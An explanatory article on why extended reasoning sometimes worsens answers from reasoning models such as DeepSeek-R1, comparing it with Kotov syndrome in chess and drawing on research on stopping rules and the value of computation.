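# When extended deliberation leads reasoning models to worse decisions

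## How reasoning models deliberate, and the chess failure they are compared with

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought in ordinary text before it answers. It restates the problem, tries a method, checks a step, and may switch to another method. OpenAI's o1 made the approach well known in 2024, and today's leading models work the same way. On mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, reasoning models do far better than models that answer straight away.

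More thinking usually improves a reasoning model's answer, but sometimes makes it worse. The model may reach the right result and then replace it with a wrong one, or switch between approaches without finishing any. It may also suddenly stop deliberating and settle on an answer it has hardly examined. Chess players call that last pattern Kotov syndrome, after the Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov, who described it in *Think Like a Grandmaster*.

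### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software running the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. A reasoning model produces its answer the same way, but first it produces a reasoning trace, which is a stretch of text between an opening marker and a closing marker.

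This loop never erases text. To revise an earlier step or try another line, which researchers call backtracking, the model writes more text, often after a "wait" or an "alternatively". Any faulty step stays in the text from which the model computes every later token. Because the model picks each token partly at random, the same question can also produce quite different traces on different tries.

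Much of what researchers know about traces comes from DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Far stronger models exist now, but DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method and let users read its traces in full. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that these traces follow a consistent pattern. The model defines the goal, breaks the problem down and reaches an interim answer. It then reconsiders the problem, often many times, before settling on a final answer. At first it tends to try new ways of setting up the problem. Later it mostly re-examines versions it has already considered, which the researchers call rumination.

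### Where the checking and backtracking come from

R1 learned to say "wait" during training, without being programmed to. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) shows how the habit arises in an experiment with a preliminary version, R1-Zero. The team started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward depended on the format and the final answer, not on the content of the reasoning. Half was for putting the reasoning between the two markers and then giving the answer. The other half was for a correct final answer, which a program could verify against the known solution or by running code on test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives the scale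 as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 (ignoring the format reward) and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question.

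Training scores each attempt as a whole, so if a correct attempt contains one check that caught an arithmetic slip and four re-checks that caught nothing, all five become more probable. Over thousands of updates, training should favor the useful habits, since attempts that contain them succeed more often, but the reward doesn't penalize re-checks that catch nothing.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew steadily longer. The team also counted ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "wait", which became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

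*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside these systems, concludes that base models already have the basic abilities used in reasoning, such as backtracking, and that reinforcement learning teaches them when to use these abilities. One piece of evidence is that researchers have found internal patterns associated with backtracking in base models before this training. It is therefore a slight overstatement to say that training *teaches* the model to backtrack. The survey also cites work in which reflection mostly confirmed the model's first answer and rarely changed it, so a trace full of "wait" may contain very little revision.

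### How the thinking ends, and who controls how much there is

A trace can end because the model produces the closing marker. Training shapes the probability of this token at every position, as it does for any other token. The basic design has no separate component that confirms that the problem is solved. A trace can also end because the software halts the reasoning at a set limit. Then either there is no answer, or the software inserts the closing marker and has the model answer from what it has written so far. The stopping rule is whatever determines when deliberation ends in a choice.

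Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to perform a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Each token requires another run of the model, so a longer trace uses more test-time compute. According to Hu and colleagues, reasoning models do not seem to compute more deeply per token than their base models, and the gains come from the longer text. A model can also use test-time compute to make several attempts in parallel. When the DeepSeek team drew 64 answers per AIME question from R1-Zero and took the most common one, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

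A thinking budget is a limit on the tokens, time or steps a model may use. A hard limit cuts the model off, while a soft limit is only an instruction to hurry. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 has trouble keeping to a token budget stated in its instructions. Hard limits also apply during training. For most of its training, R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per attempt, and an attempt that reached this limit before stating an answer could not receive the reward for a correct answer.

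An effort setting is looser than a fixed token count. The user picks a level, such as low, medium or high, and the model adjusts how much it thinks. Two questions at the same level can get traces of very different lengths, because the model still decides when to stop. Even without such a setting, R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

The rise in R1-Zero's accuracy alongside its response length doesn't prove that more thinking helps, because training was also changing the model in other ways. Better evidence comes from step 8,200, when the team doubled the cap to 65,536 tokens. Response length and accuracy both jumped, which the team attributes to the higher cap. The gain from parallel attempts is further evidence, because the model stays fixed and only the compute grows. More thinking therefore helps in general, but there are exceptions. The DeepSeek team still saw R1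 reason excessively on simpler questions, and Marjanović and colleagues found that problems have a "sweet spot", a range of trace lengths beyond which R1's accuracy falls.

### Kotov's player

Alexander Kotov's *Think Like a Grandmaster*, published in Russian in 1970 and in English in 1971, opens with a talk he gave to a room of strong amateur players. The grandmaster Smith reproduces the passage in *"Think Like a Grandmaster" by Alexander Kotov*. Kotov asks his listeners to imagine choosing between a rook move and a knight move. The player looks at the rook move first and dislikes it because it leaves a pawn undefended. The player then considers the knight move, but the opponent drives the knight away, pieces are exchanged, and a rook ends up attacking the player's queen, so the player dislikes that too. Returning to the rook move, the player finds one new reply, but the pawn is still undefended.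 The player then goes through the same knight sequence, reaches the same verdict, and returns to the rook move a third time.

Then the player glances at the clock and sees that half an hour has gone. The player suddenly thinks of moving the bishop and does so "without any analysis at all". Kotov reports that the audience laughed and applauded.

The episode has four stages, and each has a rough counterpart that a reader could look for in a reasoning trace.

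| Stage | Kotov's player | Counterpart in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Long analysis | Three looks at the rook move, two at the knight move | Many tokens on a few approaches, with returns to the same ones |
| No satisfying result | Every line ends in a position the player dislikes | No approach yields an answer that survives the model's own checks |
| Abandonment | The player sees the clock and drops both moves | The model drops the approaches with their problems unresolved |
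| Unexamined choice | The bishop move, with no calculation behind it | A final answer on which the preceding text has done hardly any work |

The last stage, playing an unexamined move, distinguishes the syndrome from other ways of thinking too long and choosing badly. In *Improve Your Chess Now*, the grandmaster Tisdall (2023) recounts a game from Reykjavik in 1996 in which he spent most of his time repeatedly calculating a rook sacrifice. He never found a line in which it worked, but he played it anyway and lost. His game differs from the syndrome because he had examined the move at length before playing it.

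A late third option is not a fault in itself, either. Tisdall also quotes the grandmaster Gregory Kaidanov on a game from 1995. Kaidanov considered and rejected a bishop move, then a knight move, and then asked what his opponent was about to do. This led him to a queen move that had not been among his original candidates. The move was excellent because it weakened the opponent's plan and prepared both of the moves he had just rejected. As in Kotov's story, two moves were rejected and a third was played, but Kaidanov knew what the third move did.

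Kotov's account is weak evidence. The rook-and-knight player is imaginary. A second example supposedly comes from a real game, in which a master goes back and forth between three possible sacrifices, runs short of time, plays a "safe" bishop move and soon has to resign. Gserper, in *How To Find The Best Chess Move*, looked up the game and found that White never played the moves Kotov gives and that the result was a draw. Gserper adds that Kotov overlooked another candidate move that wins almost at once. The name is also less established than it sounds. Smith had never heard of a "Kotov syndrome" in chess before coming across a song of that title by the rock band Rise Against. The applause suggests that players recognised themselves in the story, but data on actual games is needed to show how often this happens and whether long thought really precedes bad moves.

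Kotov's examples also leave the cause of the third stage unclear. The imaginary player fears time trouble but isn't in it yet, and the bishop move comes as a relief. The master is already short of time and wants a move that needs no calculation. *Kotov Syndrome*, a Chess.com explainer, lists fatigue as a cause alongside time pressure. These are different mechanisms, and they may not all have an equivalent in a machine.

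### The remedy, and why grandmasters dispute it

Kotov's remedy is for the player to list the candidate moves, those that look promising enough to analyse, before calculating anything. The player then analyses each candidate in turn, only once, compares the positions at the ends of the lines, and picks the best. Kotov called the resulting structure the tree of analysis.

The procedure addresses particular stages of the failure. Analysing each move only once rules out the third look at the rook move. If the player lists the candidates first, the bishop move is either analysed along with the others or never considered. Comparing the moves at the end lets a player who likes none of them finish by choosing the least bad one. Kotov's imaginary player instead keeps asking whether each move is good enough, which never ends the analysis if none of them is.

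Many strong players think the rule is too rigid. *The Candidate Moves Technique*, a training article that otherwise recommends the idea, says no grandmaster calculates this way. Smith gives the main reason, which is that in a complicated position a player often has to calculate some lines to understand the position before he can identify all the candidates. The chess author Zlotnik, who edited a later Russian edition of Kotov's book, makes the same objection in a book that Lichess reviewed. He adds that a line that narrowly fails may suggest the same idea with a different first move, which a player who followed Kotov's rule strictly would have to ignore.

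The objection is good and also applies to models. Returning to an earlier option is useful if the player has learned something since last considering it, and wasteful otherwise. Kotov's rule forbids both kinds of return, whereas R1-Zero's training allowed both and rewarded them whenever the final answer was correct.

A trace that circles between two methods and then ends on a third reads very much like the monologue of Kotov's player, but the likeness could be one of style rather than cause. R1's base model learned from web pages and e-books, largely written by people, so its text may look like human dithering whatever computation produces it. Marjanović and colleagues call the traces "thoughts" but say explicitly that they don't assume any similarity to human thoughts. A model also doesn't get tired, and it has no time limit to keep track of unless someone tells it about a budget. But player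 and model both spread a limited amount of work over several options, need a stopping rule, and continue with their failed attempts still in view. If those shared conditions produce the failure, then whatever provokes it in chess players should provoke it in models too, and something like Kotov's list of candidates should help.

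## Telling harm done by thinking from mere difficulty

Tisdall lost his Reykjavik game after spending most of his time on one rook sacrifice, but he might also have lost if he had moved quickly. He probably thought for so long because the position was hard, and hard positions are easy to lose. Likewise, when a long reasoning trace ends in a wrong answer, the difficulty of the problem may explain both the length and the error.

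Deliberation makes a decision worse if the same model, on the same problem, would have chosen better had it stopped earlier. A reasoning trace either stops at a given point or continues, so researchers can't observe both outcomes in the same trace. They need a stand-in for the trace that stopped, and how much harm they find depends heavily on which stand-in they choose.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) distinguishes two outcomes when a model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer. Verbose overthinking uses extra tokens but still ends with the right answer, while harmful overthinking ends with a wrong one. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then kept reasoning and changed its answer to herring, even though, by its own explanation, herring would increase. A long trace that corrects an early mistake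 does not count as overthinking, nor does one that is wrong throughout.

### Why it proves little that wrong answers are longer

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports this for the small open model Qwen3-8B on three datasets. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily with length across 960 traces from another small model on AIME problems, and concludes that the extra computation was largely unproductive. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports the same pattern on reasoning tasks but concludes nearly the opposite, that hard problems need more exploration. The pattern alone can't show which conclusion is right.

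To see why, take 50 easy and 50 hard problems, and a model that gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right no matter how long it thinks. It usually finishes the easy ones sooner:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that end early | 45 | 10 | 48.75 of 55 | 89% |
| Traces that end late | 5 | 40 | 28.75 of 45 | 64% |

Late answers are 25 points less accurate, although thinking did no harm. The whole gap comes from which problems ended up in which row. The table would look exactly the same if long thinking had raised accuracy on the 40 hard problems in the bottom row from 30% to 60%, so this pattern can occur even when long thinking helps a lot.

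In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) let the open model R1-32B stop reasoning on its own. Its accuracy was 71.9% on traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% on traces over 12,000. They take this gap as support for overthinking, but they also note that the traces over 8,000 tokens came mostly from harder problems. That difference in difficulty could produce such a gap even if longer thinking did no harm.

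### Asking the same question many times

One improvement is to compare long and short traces on the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models answer each question 16 times. They subtracted each question's average length and correctness from those of its traces to remove the effect of the question's difficulty. For most of the models, shorter traces were still more often right, and in mathematics the link was strongest on the harder questions.

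*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds that the link between trace length and accuracy is mostly confined to questions the model solves only some of the time. On those, accuracy peaked when a trace was about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and fell when traces were longer or much shorter. Length hardly mattered on easy questions, and the model failed the hardest ones at any length.

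Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for how hard the problem is, but a model may still get confused on one attempt and not on the next, and that confusion could cause both the length and the error. Suppose a model attempts one problem 20 times. In ten attempts it sets the problem up well, finishes quickly and is right nine times. In the other ten it misreads a condition, writes three times as much and is right four times. The long attempts look far worse, at 40% against 90%. But if the model had stopped those attempts early, perhaps only two would have been right, in which case the extra thinking doubled the number of correct answers.

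Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared pairs of answers by the same model to the same question in which both traces followed the same plan but one was at least one and a half times as long. Another language model judged whether the plans matched. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but it shrank to about zero when the plan was the same. Across 13 reasoning models on a set of competition mathematics problems, the longer trace was only half a percentage point less accurate.

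So extra words don't seem to do much damage by themselves. But comparing only traces with matching plans may exclude some of the harm that matters. If a model has a sound plan, thinks for too long and swaps it for a bad one, its trace no longer matches the short trace that kept the sound plan, and the pair drops out of the comparison. Wang and Reid's result is therefore evidence against blaming length itself, but much weaker evidence about the effect of changes of mind.

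Feng and colleagues also tried to establish causation, not just correlation. In one test, they drew 64 finished answers per question and kept the one with the shortest trace, which improved accuracy for most models. They count this as causal evidence, but such a selection rule works whenever short traces tend to be right, whatever the reason. It doesn't show that cutting the long traces short would have improved their answers.

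Their other test is more convincing because it changes the text itself. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers and found a line of reasoning that the model had tried and abandoned. They had the model continue from that point eight times, with the failed line either kept or deleted. Deleting the first failed line from DeepSeek-R1's traces raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 20.9% to 29.4%, and deleting the last one raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gained 8 to 11 points.

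The problem and the earlier reasoning stay fixed here, so leaving a failed line of reasoning in the context does seem to make later reasoning worse. The size of the effect is less certain, because Feng and colleagues used only traces already known to have ended badly, and the failed lines in those traces are probably worse than average.

### Setting the length from outside

Researchers can also set the length of the model's thinking themselves. If they run each question with both a short budget and a long one, the problems are identical in both groups and the model is equally likely to be confused at the start. The comparison is fair as long as it is between the assigned budgets. Some studies, including work on tasks with planted distractions, instead tell the model to think for a set number of tokens, such as 4,096, and then plot accuracy against the number it actually used. Confusion can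 then bias the comparison again, because a model that gets stuck may write more under the same instruction.

Another weakness of instructions is that models follow them loosely. Zhou and colleagues instead enforced token budgets directly. They ran R1-32B and a similar model, s1-32B, at every budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If a model tried to finish early, they appended "Wait", and when it reached the budget, they ended the reasoning trace and took its answer.

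On 60 AIME problems, R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. The rise is large and clear, but the declines are much less certain because they amount to only about half a problem on AIME and about five questions on GPQA.

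They also counted flips, which are changes in the model's current answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They report that flips to a wrong answer outnumber flips to a right one beyond about 7,000 tokens. But the counts don't add up. From 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, they list 142 flips to a right answer and 31 to a wrong one, which would give the model 111 more right answers than it started with on a set of 60 problems. The 7,000-token crossover is also hard to reconcile with accuracy that keeps rising until 12,000 tokens.

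Their reading of individual cases may be more useful. In 54 of 80 flips from right to wrong, they found that the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16 it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 the text had become repetitive and unfocused. This gives an idea of what harmful overthinking looks like, but not of how common it is.

Forcing a model past its natural stopping point also has a drawback. It makes the model write text it would not otherwise have written, so a decline in accuracy there may never occur in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that accuracy also falls with length when the model stops by itself. But that result comes from comparing different problems, as described earlier, so it can't settle the question.

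### Forcing an answer partway through a trace

The design closest to the definition compares a trace with its own earlier stages. Caldarella and colleagues let the model write its full trace and split it at the line breaks. At each break, they added a sentence in the model's voice saying it had suddenly got the answer, followed by the start of a final answer for the model to complete. This produces the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there. The comparison is therefore between stages of the same attempt at the same problem, including any confusion in that attempt.

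They tested mainly models that reason about images, but also two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1:

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

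The last column is the share of all questions on which at least one forced answer was right but the final answer was wrong. By definition, it equals the gap between the previous two columns, so the column and the gap are a single finding about harm. In the image models, this share ranged from about 4% to more than 20%, depending on the model and the test.

The same table also shows gains from thinking, which raised Qwen3's score on AIME from 25.0% to 58.3%. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar design with newer models, forcing an answer after each of up to 12 rounds of reasoning. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rose with the number of rounds. Average accuracy can rise even when more reasoning does harm on individual questions, as long as it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

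Caldarella and colleagues also looked for the cause of the losses by having another model compare the last correct point in each of 4,842 traces from the image models with that trace's wrong ending. These models misread the image on a later look or reached a conclusion that their own reasoning didn't support more often than they made arithmetic slips, which were not the most common error for any model on any test.

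The harm rates in the table need careful reading because they rely on an oracle, which uses the correct answer to stop each trace at the first point where the model would have given it. Qwen3's traces on GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, had about 125 pieces on average. A model that wavers between the options will probably land on the right one at some point, even if it never has good reason to stay there. Caldarella and colleagues answer that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), which is the reverse of what lucky guessing would produce. This is a fair reply to the idea that the early correct answers were all luck, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the answer each time.

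They also report that the probability of still being right falls to about 20% roughly a hundred steps after the first right answer. The selection problem probably affects this figure too, since only unusually long traces continue for another hundred steps.

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to measure how much reasoning happens after a model could have given the answer it ended with. In traces from five models on five benchmarks, they looked for the earliest step at which the forced answer matched the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer was right. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after that step. This is the best available figure, but it is an upper estimate of the waste, because a model can reach its eventual answer early, leave it and come back with better reasons. The measure also can't detect harm, because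 it compares forced answers with the model's final answer, not with the correct one.

### How the gains and losses add up

A simple model of flips helps in reading these numbers. Suppose that in each round of further thinking a share *a* of the right answers turns wrong and a share *b* of the wrong ones turns right. If accuracy before the round is *p*, accuracy after it is

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

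Accuracy stops changing when the losses, *pa*, equal the gains, (1 − *p*)*b*, which happens at *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). Accuracy moves toward this limit from any starting value.

If each round of thinking turns 4% of right answers wrong (*a* = 0.04) and 6% of wrong answers right (*b* = 0.06), accuracy approaches 60%. A set of problems at 80% loses 3.2 points in the next round and gains 1.2, so it falls to 78%. A set at 40% loses 1.6 points and gains 3.6, so it rises to 42%. The flip rates are the same for both sets, and a wrong answer is more likely to flip than a right one, but more thinking still hurts the easier set because it has more right answers to lose.

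*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. In *REIN* (2026), for example, a model reflects on a draft answer before delivering it. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%), for a net gain of 60 answers, or about two percentage points. At those rates, reflection breaks even when a model's starting accuracy is about 92%, so a model that started at 96% would lose accuracy.

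Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models by asking each question again for five rounds. The curve they calculated from a single round of flips closely matched the accuracy they then measured. But the models saw only their previous answer in each round, whereas a model writing a reasoning trace can see all its earlier text. The researchers say they don't know whether the theory carries over to long chains of thought.

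It very likely doesn't carry over exactly. With constant rates like those above, accuracy can only move steadily toward its limit, so it can't rise and then fall as Zhou and colleagues report. Such a curve could arise if the rates change as the trace grows, or if the data mix different kinds of problems. Suppose half the problems start at 20% accuracy and improve quickly (*a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.40), while the other half start at 90% and decay slowly (*a* = *b* = 0.025). Overall accuracy then climbs from 55% to nearly 80% in five rounds and afterwards sinks toward 65%. It falls because the quick gains have run out while the slow losses continue, with no change in the thinking itself at the peak.

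The flip model also shows that the harm rate can be high even when longer thinking doesn't lower accuracy. If a model is already at the 60% limit on a set of problems and thinks for 20 more rounds, its accuracy stays at 60%, so no fixed stopping point would be better than any other. But a problem that starts out wrong has a 29% chance (0.94 to the 20th power) of staying wrong in every round, so 12% of all the problems never get a right answer. An oracle that stops at the first right answer would score 88%, and the rate of harmful overthinking, as Caldarella and colleagues define it, would be 28%, which is higher than the 22% they found for Qwen3 on GPQA.

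In each of those losses, the model did have the right answer at some point and gave it up. But rescues match the losses in every round. The harm rate can therefore be high even if thinking does no damage on average, and even if nothing could prevent the losses without giving up as many rescues.

### Stopping without knowing the answer

A harder test is whether a stopping rule can beat the full trace without using the right answer. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row. Requiring five steps cut the average trace from 17.2 pieces to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Requiring two cut the trace to 5.1 pieces and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. They report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and to 14.1% with the two-step rule.

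A rule like this could plausibly raise the harm rate by stopping the model at a wrong answer it would later have corrected. But the 18.4% figure seems wrong. Accuracy plus harm rate should equal the share of questions on which any forced answer was right, and cutting traces short can't increase that share. Yet the sum rises from 76.6% for full traces to 82.7% under the five-step rule. The fall in accuracy is safer to rely on.

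Min and colleagues measured how often stopping early keeps a model from correcting a wrong answer. They applied two common stopping rules to finished traces and compared the answer at each stopping point with the final one. The first rule stopped when the model was highly confident in its forced answer. That answer was wrong 44% of the time, and in 42% of those cases the full trace ended up right. The second rule stopped after three identical answers in a row. That answer was wrong 64% of the time, and in 55% of those cases the full trace ended up right. Stopping would therefore have prevented the model from reaching a right answer roughly one time in five under the confidence rule and one in three under the repetition rule.

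Their own method waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself, then checks whether the answer is stable and confident. It saved 26.2% of the tokens on average while accuracy stayed about level, so a good part of what came after the answer was verbose overthinking. But it recovered very little of the accuracy lost to harmful overthinking. In the three models they report in most detail, average accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 2.2 points, mostly because of gains on AIME sets of 30 problems each, where a single problem is worth over three points. The oracle's gains on the text-only models were 20 points or more. The models and tests differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but nobody yet knows how to avoid most of the harm that shows up in hindsight.

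## When more thinking stops being worth its cost

An oracle can stop a reasoning trace at the first right answer because it has the answer key, but a real stopping rule has to rely on the expected benefit of further thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations* that Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed a way to do this in 1968. They treated each piece of thinking as a decision, to be taken only if the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the time and computation it takes. Good wanted to use the idea to control a chess program's search.

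### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1989) turned this proposal into a working method in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. In its simplest form,

value of a computation = expected value of the best choice after it − value of the best choice now − its cost

Suppose a chess player expects to score 0.60 with move A and 0.55 with move B, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Another minute of analysis will show that B is worth either 0.75 (with a chance of 0.2) or 0.50 (with a chance of 0.8). She gains 0.15 by switching to B in the first case, and gains nothing in the second because she plays A as she would have anyway. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the minute is worth spending only if it lowers her expected score by less than that in other ways, for instance through hurried play later in the game.

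A result matters only if it would change her choice. In Russell (2013), *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, the formula for the value of studying a move other than the current favorite adds up only the outcomes in which that move overtakes the favorite. If the minute could show only that B is worth 0.59 or 0.51, it would have no value, however much she learned about B.

More thinking never makes an ideal decider's choices worse on average, leaving aside the time and compute it takes, because the decider can always keep its original choice. More thinking can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. So if a model's accuracy falls with more thinking, even with no penalty for using tokens, the model must be handling the results of its thinking badly.

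Whether more thinking is worth its cost depends on what a right answer is worth. In the budget experiment by Zhou and colleagues, R1-32B's accuracy on AIME problems rose by two percentage points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. If that gain is real and a right answer is worth a dollar, the extra 4,000 tokens are worth buying only if they cost less than two cents per problem.

### Looking more than one step ahead

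The simple formula values each step as if it were the last, which can make a decision-maker stop too soon. Suppose option A has an estimated value of 0.60 and option B 0.50, and each of two separate checks will move B's estimate up or down by 0.08 with equal probability. One check can raise B to at most 0.58, which wouldn't change the choice, so the formula gives it no value. But two good results, which happen a quarter of the time, raise B to 0.66, or 0.06 above A. A decision-maker who gives up on B after a bad first check makes 1.5 checks on average and gains an average of 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015. The plan is therefore worthwhile if each check reduces that gain by less than 0.01.

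Russell and Wefald themselves called the one-step assumption "untenable in general". Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule calls for more computation, the best possible policy also continues, so the rule may stop too early but never too late.

The remedy is to compare stopping now with the best plan for continuing. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on systems that choose how much to compute before acting, writes this as

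F(d) = max{ W(d), F(d + 1) − c }

Here W(d) is the value of stopping after d steps, c is the penalty for each step, and F(d) is the value of choosing optimally from then on. Working backward from the last permitted step gives the right decision at every earlier step.

*OS-Pruner* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning traces. Its method trains a small add-on that decides after each step whether to stop, aiming to continue only when the expected improvement in the answer is large enough to justify the extra tokens. Many other methods stop at a fixed level of confidence. But a model that is 60% confident may be about to settle the question or may be stuck, and extra tokens are worthwhile only in the first case.

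Even the crude one-step rule can work well. Russell tested a version of it in the board game Othello against a standard search program that scored positions the same way. Russell's version tied 8–8 with a search two levels deep while examining about a fifth as many positions, and won 6–2 against a search six levels deep while examining about a sixtieth as many. The matches were short, so the scores are weak evidence that it played better, but the reduction in search is large.

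Hay and colleagues also show that the average number of thinking steps an ideal decider takes can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each step. If knowing everything about the options would improve the choice by 0.03 and each step carries a penalty of 0.001, the average can be at most 30 steps.

A single decision can run much longer. In one of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, and the other is equally likely to have a success rate of one-third or two-thirds. The decider can run simulations of the second option. A success and a failure cancel out, leaving the decider with the same beliefs as at the start, and this happens in four out of nine pairs of simulations on average. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile now, because the computation already used can't be recovered. With enough bad luck, even an optimal decider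 will use more computation than the decision is worth. Repeatedly returning to the starting point, as Kotov's player does, is therefore not always a sign of bad judgment.

### Why late choices can be less accurate even for an ideal decider

In that example, the decider knows that the options differ by a sixth. A person choosing between two dishes or two chess moves usually doesn't know how much the options differ, and this changes when it makes sense to stop deliberating.

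The standard tool for studying such choices is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to explain how long people take to decide. In the model, the decider keeps a running total of noisy evidence for one option over the other. The total fluctuates but on average drifts toward the better option, and it drifts faster when the difference between the options is larger. The decider chooses an option as soon as the total reaches that option's threshold.

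Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, work out how the threshold should change over time. For a given pair of options, the odds that a choice made at time *t* is right are

odds = exp( δ · b(t) / α² )

where δ is the drift, b(t) is the height of the threshold at that moment, and α measures the noise. Time enters the formula only through the threshold. If the threshold stays constant, early and late choices are equally accurate. If it starts at a height that gives odds of 9 to 1 and later falls to half that height, the odds drop to 3 to 1, and accuracy falls from 90% to 75%.

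A constant threshold is best when the decider knows the size of the gap. If the total is still near zero after a long time, the decider can only put that down to noise and carry on as if from the beginning. When the gap is unknown, the same evidence suggests that the options are nearly tied, so there is little to gain from finding out which is better. New evidence also changes the decider's estimates less and less as the old evidence piles up. For both reasons, the lead that one option needs before it is worth choosing shrinks toward zero. For long decisions, the threshold is approximately

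b(t) ≈ 1 / [ 2c (1/σ² + t/α²) ]

where c is the cost of each unit of time and σ is the decider's initial uncertainty about each option. With σ and α both equal to 1, the threshold after nine units of time is half what it was after four.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if such a decider starts with correct expectations about how good the options tend to be, its late choices are on average no more accurate than its early ones, and typically less accurate. Early choices come disproportionately from easy problems and from lucky runs of clear evidence. Yet forcing the decider to wait longer would make its choices more accurate, because it would have more information. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to deciders who start out less sure about one option than the other.

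A falling threshold would make longer traces less accurate even if they all stopped at the ideal moment. This weakens the evidence from comparisons of long and short traces on the same question, such as the one by Feng and colleagues. Forcing an answer partway through a trace avoids this problem.

The near-tie explanation suits choices between dishes and many chess moves, where picking the worse of two similar options does little harm, but it fits mathematics problems poorly. If a model is torn between 12 and 15, one may be right and the other worthless, however long the model hesitates. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss a related case in which the decider knows how much is at stake but not how informative the evidence will be. The threshold still falls to zero, though more slowly, because long indecision is a sign that further thinking probably won't help. A model that gives up on a hard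 problem for this reason may be right to stop, even though its mistakes still matter.

This theory is too easy to fit to data. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that almost any pattern of stopping is optimal if the cost of time changes in the right way, so researchers must measure that cost independently to show that someone stops rationally. The same caution applies to *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), which found grandmaster games consistent with the theory.

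### Why an unexamined option looks attractive

The chess player Kotov describes spends half an hour on two moves, then plays a third after almost no analysis. This can happen even without panic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moves A and B both looked worth 0.50 at first glance, and long analysis has cut them to 0.40. Move C is still at its first-glance value of 0.45, so it looks best, but only because the player hasn't yet looked for its problems. If first-glance values are generally 0.10 too high, as they were for A and B, C is worth 0.35 and is the worst of the three.

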